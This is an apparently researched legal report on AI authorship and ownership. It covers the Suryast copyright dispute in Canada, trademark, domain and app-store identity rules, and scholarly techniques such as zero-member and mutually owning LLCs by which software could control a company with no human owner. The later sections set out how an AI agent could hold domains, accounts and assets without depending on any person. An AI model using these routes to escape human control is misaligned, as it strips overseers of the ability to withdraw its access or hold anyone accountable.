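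Complete Music Update, a music-business news site, takes this to mean that US law is "pretty much fixed" on two points: a work generated entirely by AI gets no copyright, and simple text prompting is too little human input to change that. The litigation supports the first point better than the second. Thaler's case was about an image with no identified human author, so it did not settle how much a human must contribute. The stricter position on prompting comes from the Office's own decisions, including the one on *Suryast*.

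India's copyright office took a clearer position in August 2026, when it rejected Thaler's application for *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*, as Thyagarajan reports in *AI-generated work can get copyright but AI system cannot be author*. Indian law defines the author of a computer-generated work as "the person who causes the work to be created". The registrar decided that this was Thaler, who had designed DABUS and chosen its training and inputs, and that DABUS was not a person of any kind. He also rejected a comparison with companies and Hindu idols, which Indian law can treat as legal persons. The application failed because Thaler would not unconditionally correct the author's name on it.

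The Delhi High Court took up Thaler's appeal on 26 November 2026 and listed the next hearing for March 2027, according to Thyagarajan's *Delhi High Court to examine whether AI can be recognised as author*. Ankit Sahni is one of Thaler's lawyers in that case. In Canada, Deeth Williams Wall (2026) represents both Sahni in the copyright case and Thaler in his patent appeal. So the best-known attempts to put an AI's name on a register come from a small, connected group of people who want courts to rule on the question. These attempts are good tests of what registries will accept, but they are little evidence of how often ordinary applicants try the same thing.

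### Who has to prove what

Suppose a Toronto company sells posters of *Suryast* and Sahni sues. He produces his certificate, which is evidence of copyright but doesn't create it. If the company offered no evidence in reply, the certificate could be enough to establish that the copyright exists and that he owns it.

The company could, however, describe how the app works, quote Sahni's own affidavit and argue that choosing two pictures and a number took too little skill to earn copyright. The certificate would probably carry little weight against this. In *Patterned Concrete* (2021), the Federal Court remarked that certificates "may not be strong evidence" of copyright or its ownership. In practice, Sahni would have to show what he had contributed.

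Listing the AI as co-author does not help his case, because section 53 of the Copyright Act does not make the certificate evidence of who the author was. It may even hurt him, because the poster company can see from the certificate that an AI was involved and challenge his copyright on that ground. An applicant who used the same app and listed only himself would get a certificate that doesn't mention the AI, and an opponent would have to find out about it some other way. As with patents, applicants who want an enforceable right have good reason to leave the AI out.

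CIPPIC complains that the registration forces it to prove that *Suryast* is unoriginal and that an AI cannot be an author. This burden is lighter than it sounds, because both sides agree on how Sahni made the image, and whether the Act allows a machine to be an author is a legal question that calls for argument more than proof.

### What each side wants from the court

CIPPIC wants the court to declare that *Suryast* has no copyright and to expunge the registration. If the court finds that copyright exists, the clinic asks it to declare Sahni the sole author and delete RAGHAV from the entry.

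CIPPIC's argument about AI authorship relies mainly on the wording of the Act, which bases the length of copyright on the author's life and refers to the author's citizenship or residence. It also cites a 2018 Federal Court of Appeal judgment describing expression as "invariably" the product of a human mind. That judgment concerned an electrical code, so the remark helps CIPPIC but did not settle anything about machines. CIPPIC also argues that Sahni supplied only an idea, like someone who suggests a subject to a painter. It adds that *The Starry Night* is a common choice for style transfer and often appears in tutorials.

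Sahni's lawyers reply that he framed the photograph deliberately and chose the painting for its brushstrokes and its similarity to his own scene. They compare his use of the unpredictable app to Jackson Pollock throwing paint at a canvas without knowing exactly where it would land. This is a decent argument for treating Sahni as an author, but it does little to support listing RAGHAV as a co-author, because it likens the app to Pollock's paint.

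The lawyers arguing for RAGHAV's co-authorship say that the Act does not explicitly require an author to be an individual, and that it already recognises non-human "makers" of films. But the non-human makers covered by the Act are corporations, which are legal persons, and RAGHAV is not a legal person. The lawyers also say that AI authorship is a matter for Parliament and not the courts, yet they ask the court to declare RAGHAV a co-author.

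Sahni asks the court to declare him the sole author if it finds that RAGHAV is not an author. CIPPIC's second choice is the same, so the court could remove the AI and leave the rest of the entry in place, which would give Sahni a more useful certificate than he has now.

His lawyers first argue that the court should not decide any of this. They describe the case as a review of the registrar's decision to issue the certificate, and they say the court owes the registrar some deference. They also object that CIPPIC did not name the registrar as a party, which leaves a private individual to defend the system.

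The copyright lawyer Howard Knopf, writing as HPK (2026) in *Fair Dealing Week 2026*, calls the deference argument "bizarre". He says a computer accepted Sahni's $63 and issued a certificate, so nobody made a decision for a court to defer to. He also doubts that anyone still holds the post of registrar. Knopf seems to be right on the facts that CIPPIC reports. Officials chose to run a system without checks, but none of them considered whether an AI should be an author.

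### Who is allowed to object

Before it can win on any of these points, CIPPIC has to show that it had the right to bring the case. Under section 57(4) of the Act, the Federal Court can correct the register if the registrar or "any interested person" applies. The clinic admits that no one had a private stake in *Suryast*, but argues that this is a reason to let it proceed, because otherwise nobody would bring the question to court.

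The clinic's best evidence is that Parliament changed who could apply under the section in 1993, from a "person aggrieved" to an "interested person". A Senate committee heard at the time that the change was meant to let more people apply. CIPPIC also points out that the Copyright Act lacks the limit in the Trademarks Act, which allows challenges only from people whom an entry affects or who reasonably fear that it will. As a fallback, the clinic asks for public interest standing, which courts can grant to a group with a genuine stake in a serious legal issue if its lawsuit is a reasonable and effective way to settle the issue.

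Knopf doubts that CIPPIC counts as an interested person under section 57(4). He reads the cases as requiring someone with a claim of their own, such as an author, owner, licensee or party to a lawsuit. If an informed opinion about AI and copyright were enough, countless Canadians would qualify. He also questions how adversarial the case is, since Sahni accepted CIPPIC's account of the facts and took no position on its standing. In 2021 the Supreme Court of Canada refused to issue a declaration in a copyright case between York University and a licensing body because no live dispute remained between them. Knopf expects that reasoning to count against CIPPIC.

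A more recent ruling adds to the risk. In 2026 the Federal Court of Appeal set aside declarations about digital locks in a lawsuit that the news publisher Blacklock's had brought and then tried to drop. The judges held that the declarations lacked "practical utility", according to Geist (2026). They also said the action had in essence become a "reference" asking the court for specific declarations, according to the law firm Smart & Biggar.

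CIPPIC's request for declarations looks vulnerable to the same objection. Its request to correct the register is probably safer, because the Act specifically provides for an order to expunge, and such an order would change a public record. The court would still have to accept CIPPIC as an interested person.

### Five years on the register

By December 2026, the *Suryast* entry had been on the register for five years. Law firms were writing about it by February 2022, but no one challenged it until CIPPIC contacted CIPO in May 2024. The office replied that correcting the entry was not its responsibility and that anyone seeking a review would need legal advice. CIPPIC also wrote to Sahni and got no answer. It filed its case that July. To contest the certificate, which had cost $63, it eventually compiled a 349-page record that included expert evidence.

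The office's answer was incomplete. Section 57(4) leaves corrections to the court, but it names the registrar as one of those who can apply for them, so CIPO could have applied without any argument over standing.

The court case has moved slowly. In July 2025 one of the parties requested a hearing, but the docket showed no further activity by the following February. In June 2026 the court allowed Music Publishers Canada (2026), a trade association, to intervene, and the association filed its submissions on 15 July. It argues that only a human can be an author, but that courts should assess works made with AI case by case, according to the skill and judgment the human contributed. It also wants Canada to remain consistent with other countries. In early December, CIPPIC's home page did not mention a hearing or a judgment.

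The court can backdate a correction, so it could still treat the entry as wrong from the first day, but it could not undo the publicity. CIPPIC lists articles by several law firms about the registration, including one headlined "CIPO Recognizes an AI as Co-Author". Knopf replies that Canada set no legal precedent, and that he could just as easily register a roll of novelty toilet paper. He is right about the law, since the registry accepts every completed form without judging the claims in it. But readers abroad may not know this and could mistake the certificate for an official opinion.

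### Leaving authorship to the courts

In *Can AI be an author?*, a Canadian Press report carried by iNFOnews, a spokesperson for the Canadian government department that houses CIPO defended the registration system, saying it is set up so that the courts determine authorship. Anyone who believes an entry breaks the law can apply to the Federal Court, and CIPO itself "takes no position".

This design is reasonable for most disputes. Copyright exists without registration, so wrongly refusing a certificate would do little to protect the public, and wrongly granting one would not create a monopoly. Sahni's lawyers contrast this with patents and trademarks, where registration has greater consequences and the office examines applications. Authorship can also depend on details that no form would capture. The parties needed affidavits from Sahni, Gupta and an expert to argue over one picture, and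 a clerk with a few minutes per application would judge authorship less reliably.

But a court acts only when someone brings a case, and nobody has a reason to bring one over a harmless entry. If Knopf is right about standing, most people who notice a bad entry cannot challenge it, and anyone with standing has no reason to look for one. He accepts this because, in his view, a certificate that nobody enforces does no damage, and a court would settle the matter in a real infringement case. He may well be right about *Suryast*. The volume of AI-generated work is a bigger worry, since the same system would issue thousands of certificates as easily as one.

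The defence is also weaker on the narrow question of whether a machine can be an author at all. CIPO would need evidence to judge how much skill Sahni used, but not to tell that RAGHAV isn't a human being. It could require applicants to confirm that every listed author is a natural person, and its software could reject any form without that confirmation. Applicants could still lie or leave the AI out, but the register would no longer present an app as an author. Knopf thinks the government could presumably fix this by regulation, without waiting for Parliament.

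The government has considered the wider issue but has not settled it. In a consultation on AI and copyright that preceded CIPPIC's case, it said it was open to different approaches, including limiting protection to human-created works and giving AI-generated works similar protection. Global News' *Canada's AI strategy doesn't mention copyright. Ottawa says 'stay tuned'* reports that the government's roughly 50-page national AI strategy does not contain the word "copyright".

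## Trademarks, domain names and app stores

Canada's copyright office registered an app as an author because nothing in its process required an author to be a person. The rules of trademark offices, domain registrars and app stores, by contrast, allow only humans and legally recognised organisations to register, so an AI should not be able to do so in its own right. How well these rules hold depends on each operator's checks, which range from an examiner's review to a code sent by email.

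### Who can register a trademark

A trademark is a name, logo or other sign that shows customers whose goods they are buying. The US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) accepts applications from natural persons (human beings) and juristic persons. *Application Requirements*, a chapter of the USPTO's examining manual, lists corporations, partnerships, unions and other organisations "capable of suing and being sued" as juristic persons. Neither a division of a company nor an AI can apply, because neither is a legal entity of its own. The European Union's trademark office, the EUIPO, similarly allows any natural or legal person to own an EU trademark.

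A US trademark application is void if the applicant did not own the mark at the time of filing or, for a mark not yet in use, did not genuinely intend to use it. Substituting the right applicant cannot fix the application. Japan's patent office, by contrast, gave Thaler the chance to replace DABUS with a human. Someone who applied for a US trademark in an AI's name would probably have to start again with a later filing date, and could lose the mark to a competitor who had applied in the meantime.

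A US examiner considers whether the mark is distinctive and whether it is too close to an earlier one. If the mark is already in use, the applicant must also send a specimen, such as a photograph of the label on a product. The EUIPO does not ask for proof of use before registration. It refuses marks that merely describe the goods, but it does not refuse a mark for resembling an earlier one, so owners of earlier marks have to watch for new applications and oppose them within three months of publication.

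Neither office asks who thought of the mark. Trademark law has no equivalent of an inventor or author, so an applicant never has to mention that an AI came up with the brand name. An AI could be named only in the field for the owner.

The USPTO does check who is filing. Since 2022, people who file trademark forms have needed an account tied to a verified identity, and the office's 2024 guidance on AI tools limits those accounts to natural persons. Applicants must also give a domicile. USPTO rules define a company's domicile as the headquarters from which its senior executives or officers "ordinarily direct and control" its activities, and a post-office box is not usually accepted. A company run by software, with no executives, would struggle to give a domicile honestly, though the office would probably accept a plausible street address without question.

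In the EU, registering a trademark creates the exclusive right to it. In the United States, the right comes from using the trademark, and registration adds a nationwide presumption that the trademark is valid and that the registrant owns it.

### How 52,000 improper filings got in

On 6 August 2025 the USPTO terminated more than 52,000 trademark applications and registrations connected to a single foreign filing firm. The law firm Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney identifies it in *USPTO Terminates Over 50,000 Trademark Applications And Registrations* (2025) as a group of subsidiaries of Shenzhen Chenhaiyun Tech, known collectively as Seller Growth. According to the USPTO (2025), the firm sought out US-licensed attorneys, then misused their credentials and faked their electronic signatures. It also signed documents in other people's names, misused USPTO accounts and submitted fake specimens.

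Nothing suggests that AI was involved, but the case is good evidence of what an examining registry can miss. The total includes registrations as well as applications, so some of these filings had passed a full examination. Examiners had studied the marks, but many of the faults concerned who had signed the forms and whether they had the authority to do so.

Identity checks have a similar limit, since they can establish that an account belongs to a real attorney but not that the attorney is the one using it. The office would see no difference between a cooperative lawyer and an AI agent working through that lawyer's account. The agent could still break the signature rules. The USPTO has also terminated applications because a firm called Stelcore improperly entered the signatures of applicants and attorneys (USPTO), and an agent that typed its user's signature into a form might put the application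 at risk in the same way.

The USPTO removes bad entries more readily than the South African patent office or the Canadian copyright office. It acted against Seller Growth on its own authority, without waiting for a competitor to sue. According to the USPTO's *Administrative sanctions process*, sanctions usually take effect immediately, and an applicant can normally revive a terminated application only by proving that the order included it by mistake. Anyone, even without a personal stake, can also ask the office to expunge a registration for a mark its owner never used. CIPPIC has no such route in Canada.

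However, the clean-up comes late, and some offenders return. In December 2021 the office sanctioned another company, Shenzhen Huanyee, over more than 15,000 filings. Its practitioner had at least three USPTO accounts, which several people were using, according to BakerHostetler's *USPTO Sanctions Chinese Law Firm for Fraud*. Bloomberg Government's *Patent Office Threatens to Sanction Chinese Trademark Filing Firm* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the office threatened the same company with sanctions over more than 19,000 submissions. Some of these submissions may be old, but the office was still dealing with the company more than four years after first sanctioning it. The USPTO's *Fighting fraud* reports 11 orders in a recent six-month period, covering around 10,500 applications and registrations.

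### The contract behind a domain name

A domain name such as example.com depends on a chain of contracts. ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates the internet's naming system, accredits companies called registrars to sell names. Each registrar makes a contract with its customer, the registrant. Under ICANN's *Registrar Accreditation Agreement* (2023), the registrant "must be a person or legal entity". Under ICANN's *Registration Data Policy* (2026), if the customer enters an organisation's name, that organisation counts as the registrant. These rules cover general endings such as .com and .org, while national endings such as .de have their own.

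A registrar has 15 days after a sale to check the customer's contact details. It must confirm that the required fields are filled in and that the email address, telephone number and postal address are in the proper format. Where feasible, it must also confirm that the parts of the address fit together, for example that the street exists in the city. It then verifies either the email address or the telephone number, typically by sending a code that the customer must return. If the customer doesn't reply, the registrar must check the details manually or suspend the domain.

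These checks don't require an identity document or a search of a company register. An AI agent with its own email inbox could pass them, because returning the code proves only that someone or something can read messages sent to that address. The rule that a registrant must be a person therefore depends more on the customer's word than on any check.

Under ICANN's agreement, a registrar can suspend or cancel a domain registration if the registrant wilfully gives inaccurate details or takes more than 15 days to answer a question about them. But someone has to become suspicious first, and outsiders are unlikely to notice a problem because registrars often redact the registrant's name from the public record to comply with privacy law. Some registrars do this for every customer.

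ICANN's agreement also covers customers who register a domain name and let someone else use it. The registrant on record must accept liability for harm caused by wrongful use of the name, unless it identifies the user within seven days to a party with reasonable evidence of that harm. This makes the registrant a kind of nominee. A human who registered a domain for an AI to run could hardly escape liability this way, because there would be no other person to name.

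The registrant can use the name while the contract lasts, but can lose it in many ways. The registration lapses if nobody renews it. A trademark owner can bring a complaint under ICANN's Uniform Domain Name Dispute Resolution Policy, an out-of-court procedure that can end with the domain being cancelled or handed over. Registrars also keep broad powers. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company and registrar, can cancel or suspend a name at its "unlimited and sole discretion" for several reasons, including avoiding legal liability, under its *Domain Registration Agreement* (2026).

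### Domains bought by AI agents

For years, the checkout page was the practical obstacle to software buying a domain. It had a card form and often a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to block bots, according to Namefi's *How AI Agents Buy Domains Without a Human (2026)* (2026). Namefi is a registrar that sells to agents, so it has an interest in such purchases. Registrars have since begun removing the obstacle deliberately. In July 2025 Name.com announced an interface designed for coding agents, according to Namefi's *AI-Agentic Domain Platforms* (2026).

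Cloudflare followed on 15 April 2026 with an interface that lets an agent search for a name, check its price and register it within seconds. The agent has to supply only the domain name, according to Cloudflare's *Register domains wherever you build* (2026). If the account has a default contact, Cloudflare enters that contact as the registrant. It also charges the account's default payment method and hides the registrant's details from the public. Its documentation instructs agents to ask the user's permission before buying, but Cloudflare leaves it to the human to design a process that ensures they do.

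Two weeks later, Cloudflare and the payments company Stripe let agents open the account as well. After the user signs in to Stripe, the agent chooses a service from a catalogue, and Stripe vouches for the user's identity. If the user's email address has no Cloudflare account, Cloudflare creates one and gives the agent credentials to use it. Stripe pays with a token, so the agent never sees the card number. By default, the agent can spend up to $100 a month with any one provider, enough for 11 .com domains at the $8.57 price in Cloudflare's example.

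When an AI agent buys a domain through Cloudflare, the contract is in the name of the agent's user or the user's company. A summary on Cloudflare's blog announced that "agents can now be Cloudflare customers", but in the full post Cloudflare (2026) describes the agents as acting on behalf of their users, and a human must accept the terms of service. The contract defines the registrant as the "individual or entity" that accepts the agreement or uses the service. Anyone who accepts for a company must have authority to bind it, and the company then becomes the customer.

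Some newer services make it harder to find the human behind a domain. Bloomfilter lets an agent register domains with only a cryptocurrency wallet, without a login or credit card. Namefi also accepts payment from an agent's wallet without an account, according to its *Pay for Domains with a Crypto Wallet*. A program can control a wallet if it has the private key. Without an account or card, the contact details may be the only link to a person, and under ICANN's rules registrars check only that those details are in the right format and that a message sent to them gets a reply.

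Namefi can issue a digital token that represents control of a domain. Whoever has the token can transfer the domain to another wallet without asking the registrar, and the transfer is generally final. An AI agent with its own wallet could therefore control a domain that its user would struggle to take back. However, the underlying registration still needs a registrant, and Namefi's *Can an AI Agent Own a Domain?* accepts that this must be a person or a legal entity. A trademark owner would bring a complaint against that registrant, regardless of who had the token.

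### Developer accounts and the D-U-N-S number

App stores ask for more evidence than domain registrars do. Apple enrols developers as individuals or organisations. An individual must be an adult and enrol under their legal name, and Apple may ask for government identification. An organisation must be a legal entity, so a trading name or branch office is not enough. The person enrolling it must have authority to bind it to contracts.

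The organisation also needs a D-U-N-S number, a nine-digit identifier issued by the business-data company Dun & Bradstreet. Google also requires one from organisations that open Play store accounts. The number helps the store match an applicant to an existing business with a name and address on file, but it does not show who makes the decisions there. Dun & Bradstreet takes much of its data from company registers, so a strict check at the app store can depend partly on a registry, such as Oregon's, that checks only paperwork.

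App stores also review the apps themselves, a step that domain registration lacks. Apple checks each app and update against its guidelines on matters like safety, privacy and payments. Google also reviews apps, and it requires developers with new personal accounts to test an app with at least 12 people for two weeks before publishing it. An AI agent could write an app that passes these reviews, since reviewers judge the app and do not ask who programmed it. The test may be harder for an agent working alone, because it would have to recruit the testers.

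An approved developer gets an account and permission to distribute apps under the store's terms. The store's operator can reject an update, remove an app or close the account without going to court. Either side can also end Apple's developer agreement on 30 days' notice without giving a reason.

Android phones can also install apps from outside Google's store, and Google long did not check the identities of those apps' developers. In March 2026, it launched a developer verification programme to stop malicious developers from "hiding behind anonymity" (Google, 2026). By June, developers had registered millions of apps, which accounted for nearly all installs from Google Play and a large majority of those from elsewhere. Developers must give their legal name, address, email address and telephone number, and may also have to provide government identification, according to Digital Watch's *Google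 to require developer identity checks for sideloaded Android apps*.

Google plans to start enforcing developer verification in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand on 30 September 2026, but it has narrowed what it will enforce on that date. Google's *Android developer verification timeline* originally required a verified developer for all apps on certified devices in those countries. The later schedule in Google's *Android developer verification* starts with apps from participating stores and extends the requirement to all apps worldwide in 2027. Seven stores are taking part, including Google Play and Samsung's Galaxy Store, according to Help Net Security's *Google sets timeline for Android developer verification enforcement*.

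Certified devices are those that come with Google's services. According to F-Droid, an independent app store, they make up more than 95% of Android devices outside China, as reported in The Hacker News' *Google Sets Sept. 30 Deadline for Android Developer Verification in Four Countries* (2026). As exceptions to the programme, Google scheduled a special account type for developers who distribute apps on a small scale and an "advanced flow" for experienced users who want to install unverified apps.

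Google is tightening its identity checks in the same year that domain registrars are making it easier for agents to buy domains. Both still require a legal person, but Google wants stronger evidence of who that person is, while Cloudflare relies on Stripe to confirm it and lets software handle the remaining steps.

### Operating an account and holding one

No trademark office, domain registrar or app store is known to have accepted an AI as a registrant in its own right. The evidence is strongest for domains. Namefi, which would have a commercial reason to publicise such a case, found no ICANN policy or court ruling on whether an AI can hold legal title to a domain. For trademarks and app stores, the conclusion is based mainly on rules that exclude AIs and the absence of reports that any AI has got past them.

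A false entry could easily go unnoticed, especially in a domain registration. Someone could type an AI's name into the registrant field, return the emailed code and turn on privacy protection, and hardly anyone could then see the name. The AI still would not be a registrant in any useful sense, because it could not sue the registrar for breach of contract, and the registrar could cancel the domain once it learned the details were false.

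Cloudflare and Namefi sell services that let an agent operate an account, which gives it some control over the account but doesn't make it the legal holder of anything. Suppose a freelance designer lets an agent buy a domain, build a shop and publish an app under her accounts. Even if the agent does all the work for a year without her looking, she keeps the domain and the app if she revokes its credentials, and she has to respond if a customer sues over the shop.

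An agent with a domain and a developer account can find customers, take payments and distribute software to millions of phones. If it misbehaved, it could do a good deal of damage before anyone withdrew its access, regardless of whose name was on the contract.

### How much depends on the company

Company registration may be the decisive step, since all these registers require a legal person. An AI that controlled a company could use it to own a trademark, register a domain and enrol as a developer. None of the registers checks who controls a company in the way it checks that the company exists. Registering a domain could also help with developer enrolment, because Apple expects an organisation to have a website on its own domain, and an agent could buy that domain in the company's name.

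The conclusion is too strong in one respect, because an AI can get the same practical access without a company if a person lends it their name. Individuals can register trademarks and domains and open developer accounts in their own names. For small projects, using a person's name is simpler than forming a company, and it is how Cloudflare expects people to use its service.

An AI system acting through a company would still need a person's help to file a trademark application or publish an app. The USPTO ties each filing account to a verified human, and Apple requires a person who can legally bind the organisation. These checks would not reveal that an AI was giving the instructions, but the person would have to agree to take part and could later refuse to continue or disclose the arrangement. Domain registration is the weak point because an AI agent might manage it without any human's cooperation,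 though it would risk losing the name if anyone investigated.

Company registration matters most for an AI agent that is meant to keep its assets without depending on any particular person. If the agent relies on its designer for access, that access ends when she changes her mind or dies, and everything the agent built belongs to her or her heirs. A company can keep its trademarks, domains and accounts as the people around it change, provided another human is always available to sign when a register requires it. Whether an AI could keep its assets through a company with no human owner depends on company law.

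## How software could control a company that has no human owner

In the United States, the limited liability company (LLC) leaves more room for software than any other type of company. Its founder files a short certificate with the state. Under the Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act, a template for more than twenty states' LLC laws, the certificate gives basic details such as the company's name, its address and its registered agent, who accepts legal papers for it. The company's owners, called members, set the rules for running it in an operating agreement. They don't have to file this agreement, so the registry usually never receives it.

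Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, first argued in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014) that a company's private operating agreement could put software in charge of it. *Autonomous Legal Entities are Already Possible Under American Law*, also by Bayern, explains that some businesses already pay their owners by formulas that only software calculates, and that the result is enforceable if the operating agreement makes it so. Bayern sees no reason why an agreement could not make all of a company's decisions depend on a program in the same way, as long as a court can verify what the program decided.

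The program does not have to be intelligent. One of Bayern's examples is a simple online service that brokers cloud storage in exchange for cryptocurrency. No one has to decide whether a machine deserves rights either, because the rights belong to the company.

### A company whose only owner leaves

Bayern's original technique has four steps, which he sets out again in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (2019). The table follows the uniform act.

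| Step | What the law asks for | What the registry receives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A founder forms an LLC and becomes its only member | A certificate of organisation | The company's name, address and registered agent |
| She adopts an operating agreement under which the company does what a program decides | An agreement, which can stay private | Nothing |
| She transfers the program and any equipment it needs to the company | Nothing special, since an LLC can own property | Nothing |
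| She withdraws, leaving a "zero-member LLC" | A new member within 90 days, unless the agreement provides otherwise | Nothing at the time |

The registry might not learn of the founder's departure even from the reports that most states require every year or two. Few states asked for owners' names in those reports when the US Government Accountability Office checked in 2006.

The company that remains would still have to obey the law, and it would sometimes need human help. If someone sued it and nobody responded, it would lose by default. Bayern suggests that the program could hire a lawyer when needed, or that the founder could put one on retainer before she leaves.

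The second step could fail in New York. In two recent decisions, an appeal court there held that an LLC is not bound by its own operating agreement unless the company itself has signed it, according to the law firm Smith, Gambrell & Russell (2025). Stradley Ronon's *Drawing the Line When Operating Agreements Govern the Relationships* explains that the uniform act binds the company without a signature. Neither firm was writing about AI, but if the founder alone signed the agreement and then withdrew, it might bind nobody, and the program would have no legal authority over the company. She could avoid this by also signing on the company's behalf while she was still its member.

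### Whether the empty company would last

Most of the disagreement is about the founder's withdrawal. The uniform act dissolves an LLC after 90 consecutive days without members, but Bayern argues that this rule is a default that an operating agreement can change or remove. The rule is not on the act's list of dissolution rules that an agreement cannot alter, and a comment by the act's drafters describes it as a default. New York's statute allows 180 days "or such other period as is provided" in the operating agreement. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026) also finds it likely that current law permits zero-member LLCs, reasoning that a legislature that wanted to prohibit them would have made dissolution mandatory after 90 days.

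The lawyer Matthew Scherer disagrees in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018). According to Bayern, Scherer's main argument rests on definitions. New York defines an LLC as an organisation "of one or more persons", so a company that loses its last member would stop being an LLC. Scherer also reads the uniform act as allowing only members or managers to run an LLC. He thinks courts would reject a company with nobody in it as an absurd result that no legislature intended.

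Bayern replies that New York's definition applies only "unless the context otherwise requires", and that the same statute lets an LLC exist for a time without members. The uniform act allows founders to create "shelf" LLCs, which have no members until somebody wants to use them. Virginia also allows them and sets no default time limit for finding a member.

These replies show that an LLC can exist without members, but not that it can do so permanently. A shelf company has no members only until its first one joins. The 90 or 180 days seem intended for finding a new member, for example after a sole owner dies, and a court could read "such other period" as permission for a longer search. In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), the law professor Lynn LoPucki calls Bayern's reading of both statutes questionable, although he believes that software can control companies in several other ways. Virginia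 may be more promising for a zero-member LLC, because a founder there would not have to rely on overriding a deadline.

Even if Bayern is wrong, the company would still exist on day 91. Dissolution begins a winding-up period, which can take years and which non-members can manage. During this period, the company can still sell assets and bring lawsuits. Bayern suggests that a program could also control a company at this stage, but the program would only have authority to close the business down, which is of little use to an AI that is meant to keep its assets.

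### Two companies that own each other

Bayern's second technique avoids the 90-day rule. The founder forms two LLCs, A and B, and gives each an operating agreement that defers to the program. She then makes B a member of A and A a member of B, and withdraws from both. Each company now has exactly one member, as the law requires, and LLC statutes allow that member to be another company.

The registry receives two ordinary certificates. If the state later asked for members' names, each company would truthfully name the other. The founder could also form the two companies in different states, so that neither registry had both certificates.

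For ordinary corporations, Delaware law stops a subsidiary from voting the shares it owns in its parent, because directors could otherwise use those votes to keep themselves in office. LLC statutes typically have no such rule. Bayern adds that neither company would need to vote, since their operating agreements already require both to follow the program.

LoPucki doubts the zero-member version but accepts this one, which he thinks probably works under the LLC laws of all or nearly all US states. Scherer's argument from definitions has little force here because both companies have a member, but his argument from absurdity is as strong as before. A judge who thinks every company needs a human behind it is unlikely to be persuaded by two companies whose only members are each other.

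The pair also differs from the zero-member LLC in who can change the operating agreement. By default, an LLC's sole member can rewrite the agreement at any time. B is the sole member of A, and the program directs B, so the program could presumably rewrite A's agreement, including any limits the founder had put in it. To make those limits last, the founder would have to restrict amendments before leaving. The uniform act lets her do this, for example by requiring an outsider's approval.

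### Human members who cannot interfere

A founder could get much the same result without removing every human. Bayern imagines an LLC with 1,000 members, chosen largely at random and each paid a small sum to join. Any new decision or change to the operating agreement needs the consent of 990 members, and the founder pays 20 to promise to vote no. The program keeps running the company because the members can never gather enough votes to stop it. Four friends of the project could do the same more cheaply, with an agreement that only a unanimous vote can override the program.

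Members of a deadlocked LLC can ask a court to dissolve it, but courts rarely agree. Bayern suggests that the founder could also have the members promise in advance not to ask.

Scherer may accept that arrangements of this kind would work in practice. Bayern quotes a 2017 blog post in which Scherer wrote that he did not see "any provisions that would obviously prevent or even discourage such a setup". The two therefore disagree less than it first appears. Scherer denies that the law recognises a company with no members, but a company whose members leave everything to software is much harder to object to, because no rule requires owners to pay attention.

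In the simplest arrangement, one willing human stays on as the only member and lets the program decide. Bayern considers this fragile because that person can change the agreement and take the money. Whether humans still have control depends on whether they could refuse and in practice would. By that test, a sole member may have given the AI only control that they can take back, while Bayern's 1,000 members have lost control.

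Bayern sees little new risk in removing the last human from a company, since a single willing collaborator can already give software nearly all the same abilities. LoPucki is more worried, for three reasons. First, almost any human controller would refuse to do some things that software might do. Second, police can threaten a human with prison, and friends can apply pressure. Third, software can copy itself into a new company within hours, whereas copying a human-run company requires recruiting somebody to run it.

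The point about copying is weaker than the other two, because one person can own many companies and let the same program run them all. But investigators could question that person, and LoPucki cites research finding that front men for criminal companies usually confess when the police arrive.

### Corporations and the human director

Bayern concentrated on LLCs because he thought software could not control a corporation. Corporation statutes generally require a board of directors made up of natural persons. LoPucki noticed that Delaware's statute requires a board "except as may be otherwise provided" in the law or in the corporation's founding certificate. To test this, he formed BA 230 Corporation in 2016, with a certificate stating that it had no board and that a company called BA 230 LLC would manage it. Delaware accepted the filing. It also accepted an annual tax report that named no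 director, and in August 2017 it still listed the corporation as in good standing.

LoPucki treats Delaware's acceptance of the filing as one piece of evidence that the law allows a corporation with no human manager. He also cites the wording of the statute and the opinions of other scholars, which are better evidence than a filing that nobody has challenged in court. The experiment does show that the registry would not have stopped an AI at this step.

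The Model Business Corporation Act also lets shareholders agree to do without a board. Where the law requires human directors, an AI could have the company hire some. LoPucki describes a large market in nominee directors, who typically agree to resign on request. The Guardian reported in 2012 that two people were each listed as directors of more than 4,000 companies. Directors must by law act in the company's interests, whoever appointed them, but someone who sits on 4,000 boards can hardly consider each decision.

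Other countries are stricter. LoPucki checked eight jurisdictions outside the United States and found none that allowed founders to create a company without members. The table combines his findings with those of *Company Law and Autonomous Systems*, a study of German, Swiss and UK law by Bayern, Burri and colleagues. It describes the law as of 2017 and 2018.

| Form | Can it do without human owners? | Must a human hold office? |
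| --- | --- | --- |
| Cayman Islands LLC | Yes: companies can be members and can own each other | No |
| UK company | Companies can be members, but a subsidiary cannot own its parent | Yes, one director |
| UK limited liability partnership | Yes: both of its two members can be companies | No |
| German GmbH (limited company) | Disputed; most scholars accept a memberless company only until it is dissolved | Yes, one director |
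| Swiss LLC | Companies can be members, but circular ownership is banned | Yes, one managing officer |
| Swiss foundation | Yes: it never has members | Yes, three trustees |

Daniel Häusermann, one of Bayern's co-authors, extended the Swiss analysis in a separate paper. A Swiss company can let software make its management decisions, but it must still have a human director. Directors who delegate to human managers are normally liable only if they choose, instruct or supervise those managers badly. A Swiss court might deny this protection to a director who delegated to software, and hold the director liable for every decision the software made. Shareholders could promise to cover the cost. An AI could therefore run a Swiss company in practice if someone were willing to serve as director and accept the risk of liability.

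A Swiss foundation has no owners who could interfere, but it needs three human trustees and is under permanent government supervision. It also needs a purpose that benefits someone, so a foundation that existed only to keep an AI running might be unlawful.

Ordinary paperwork requirements can end a UK partnership that has no members. No rule expressly ends a partnership when both members leave at the same moment, but members have to authenticate its annual accounts, so a partnership without any could not file them. The registrar could eventually strike it off as inactive, and a creditor could ask a court to wind it up sooner. Bayern and colleagues conclude that it is safer to keep two companies as members.

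### Laws for organisations run on a blockchain

Some legislatures have written rules for companies that software runs. Most had in mind the decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), a group that manages its money and votes through smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain (a ledger that many computers keep jointly). A 2018 Vermont law lets an LLC "provide for its governance, in whole or in part, through blockchain technology". By 2021 several states had changed their law to accommodate businesses that operate entirely through computer code, according to *Autonomous Corporate Personhood* (Reyes, 2021).

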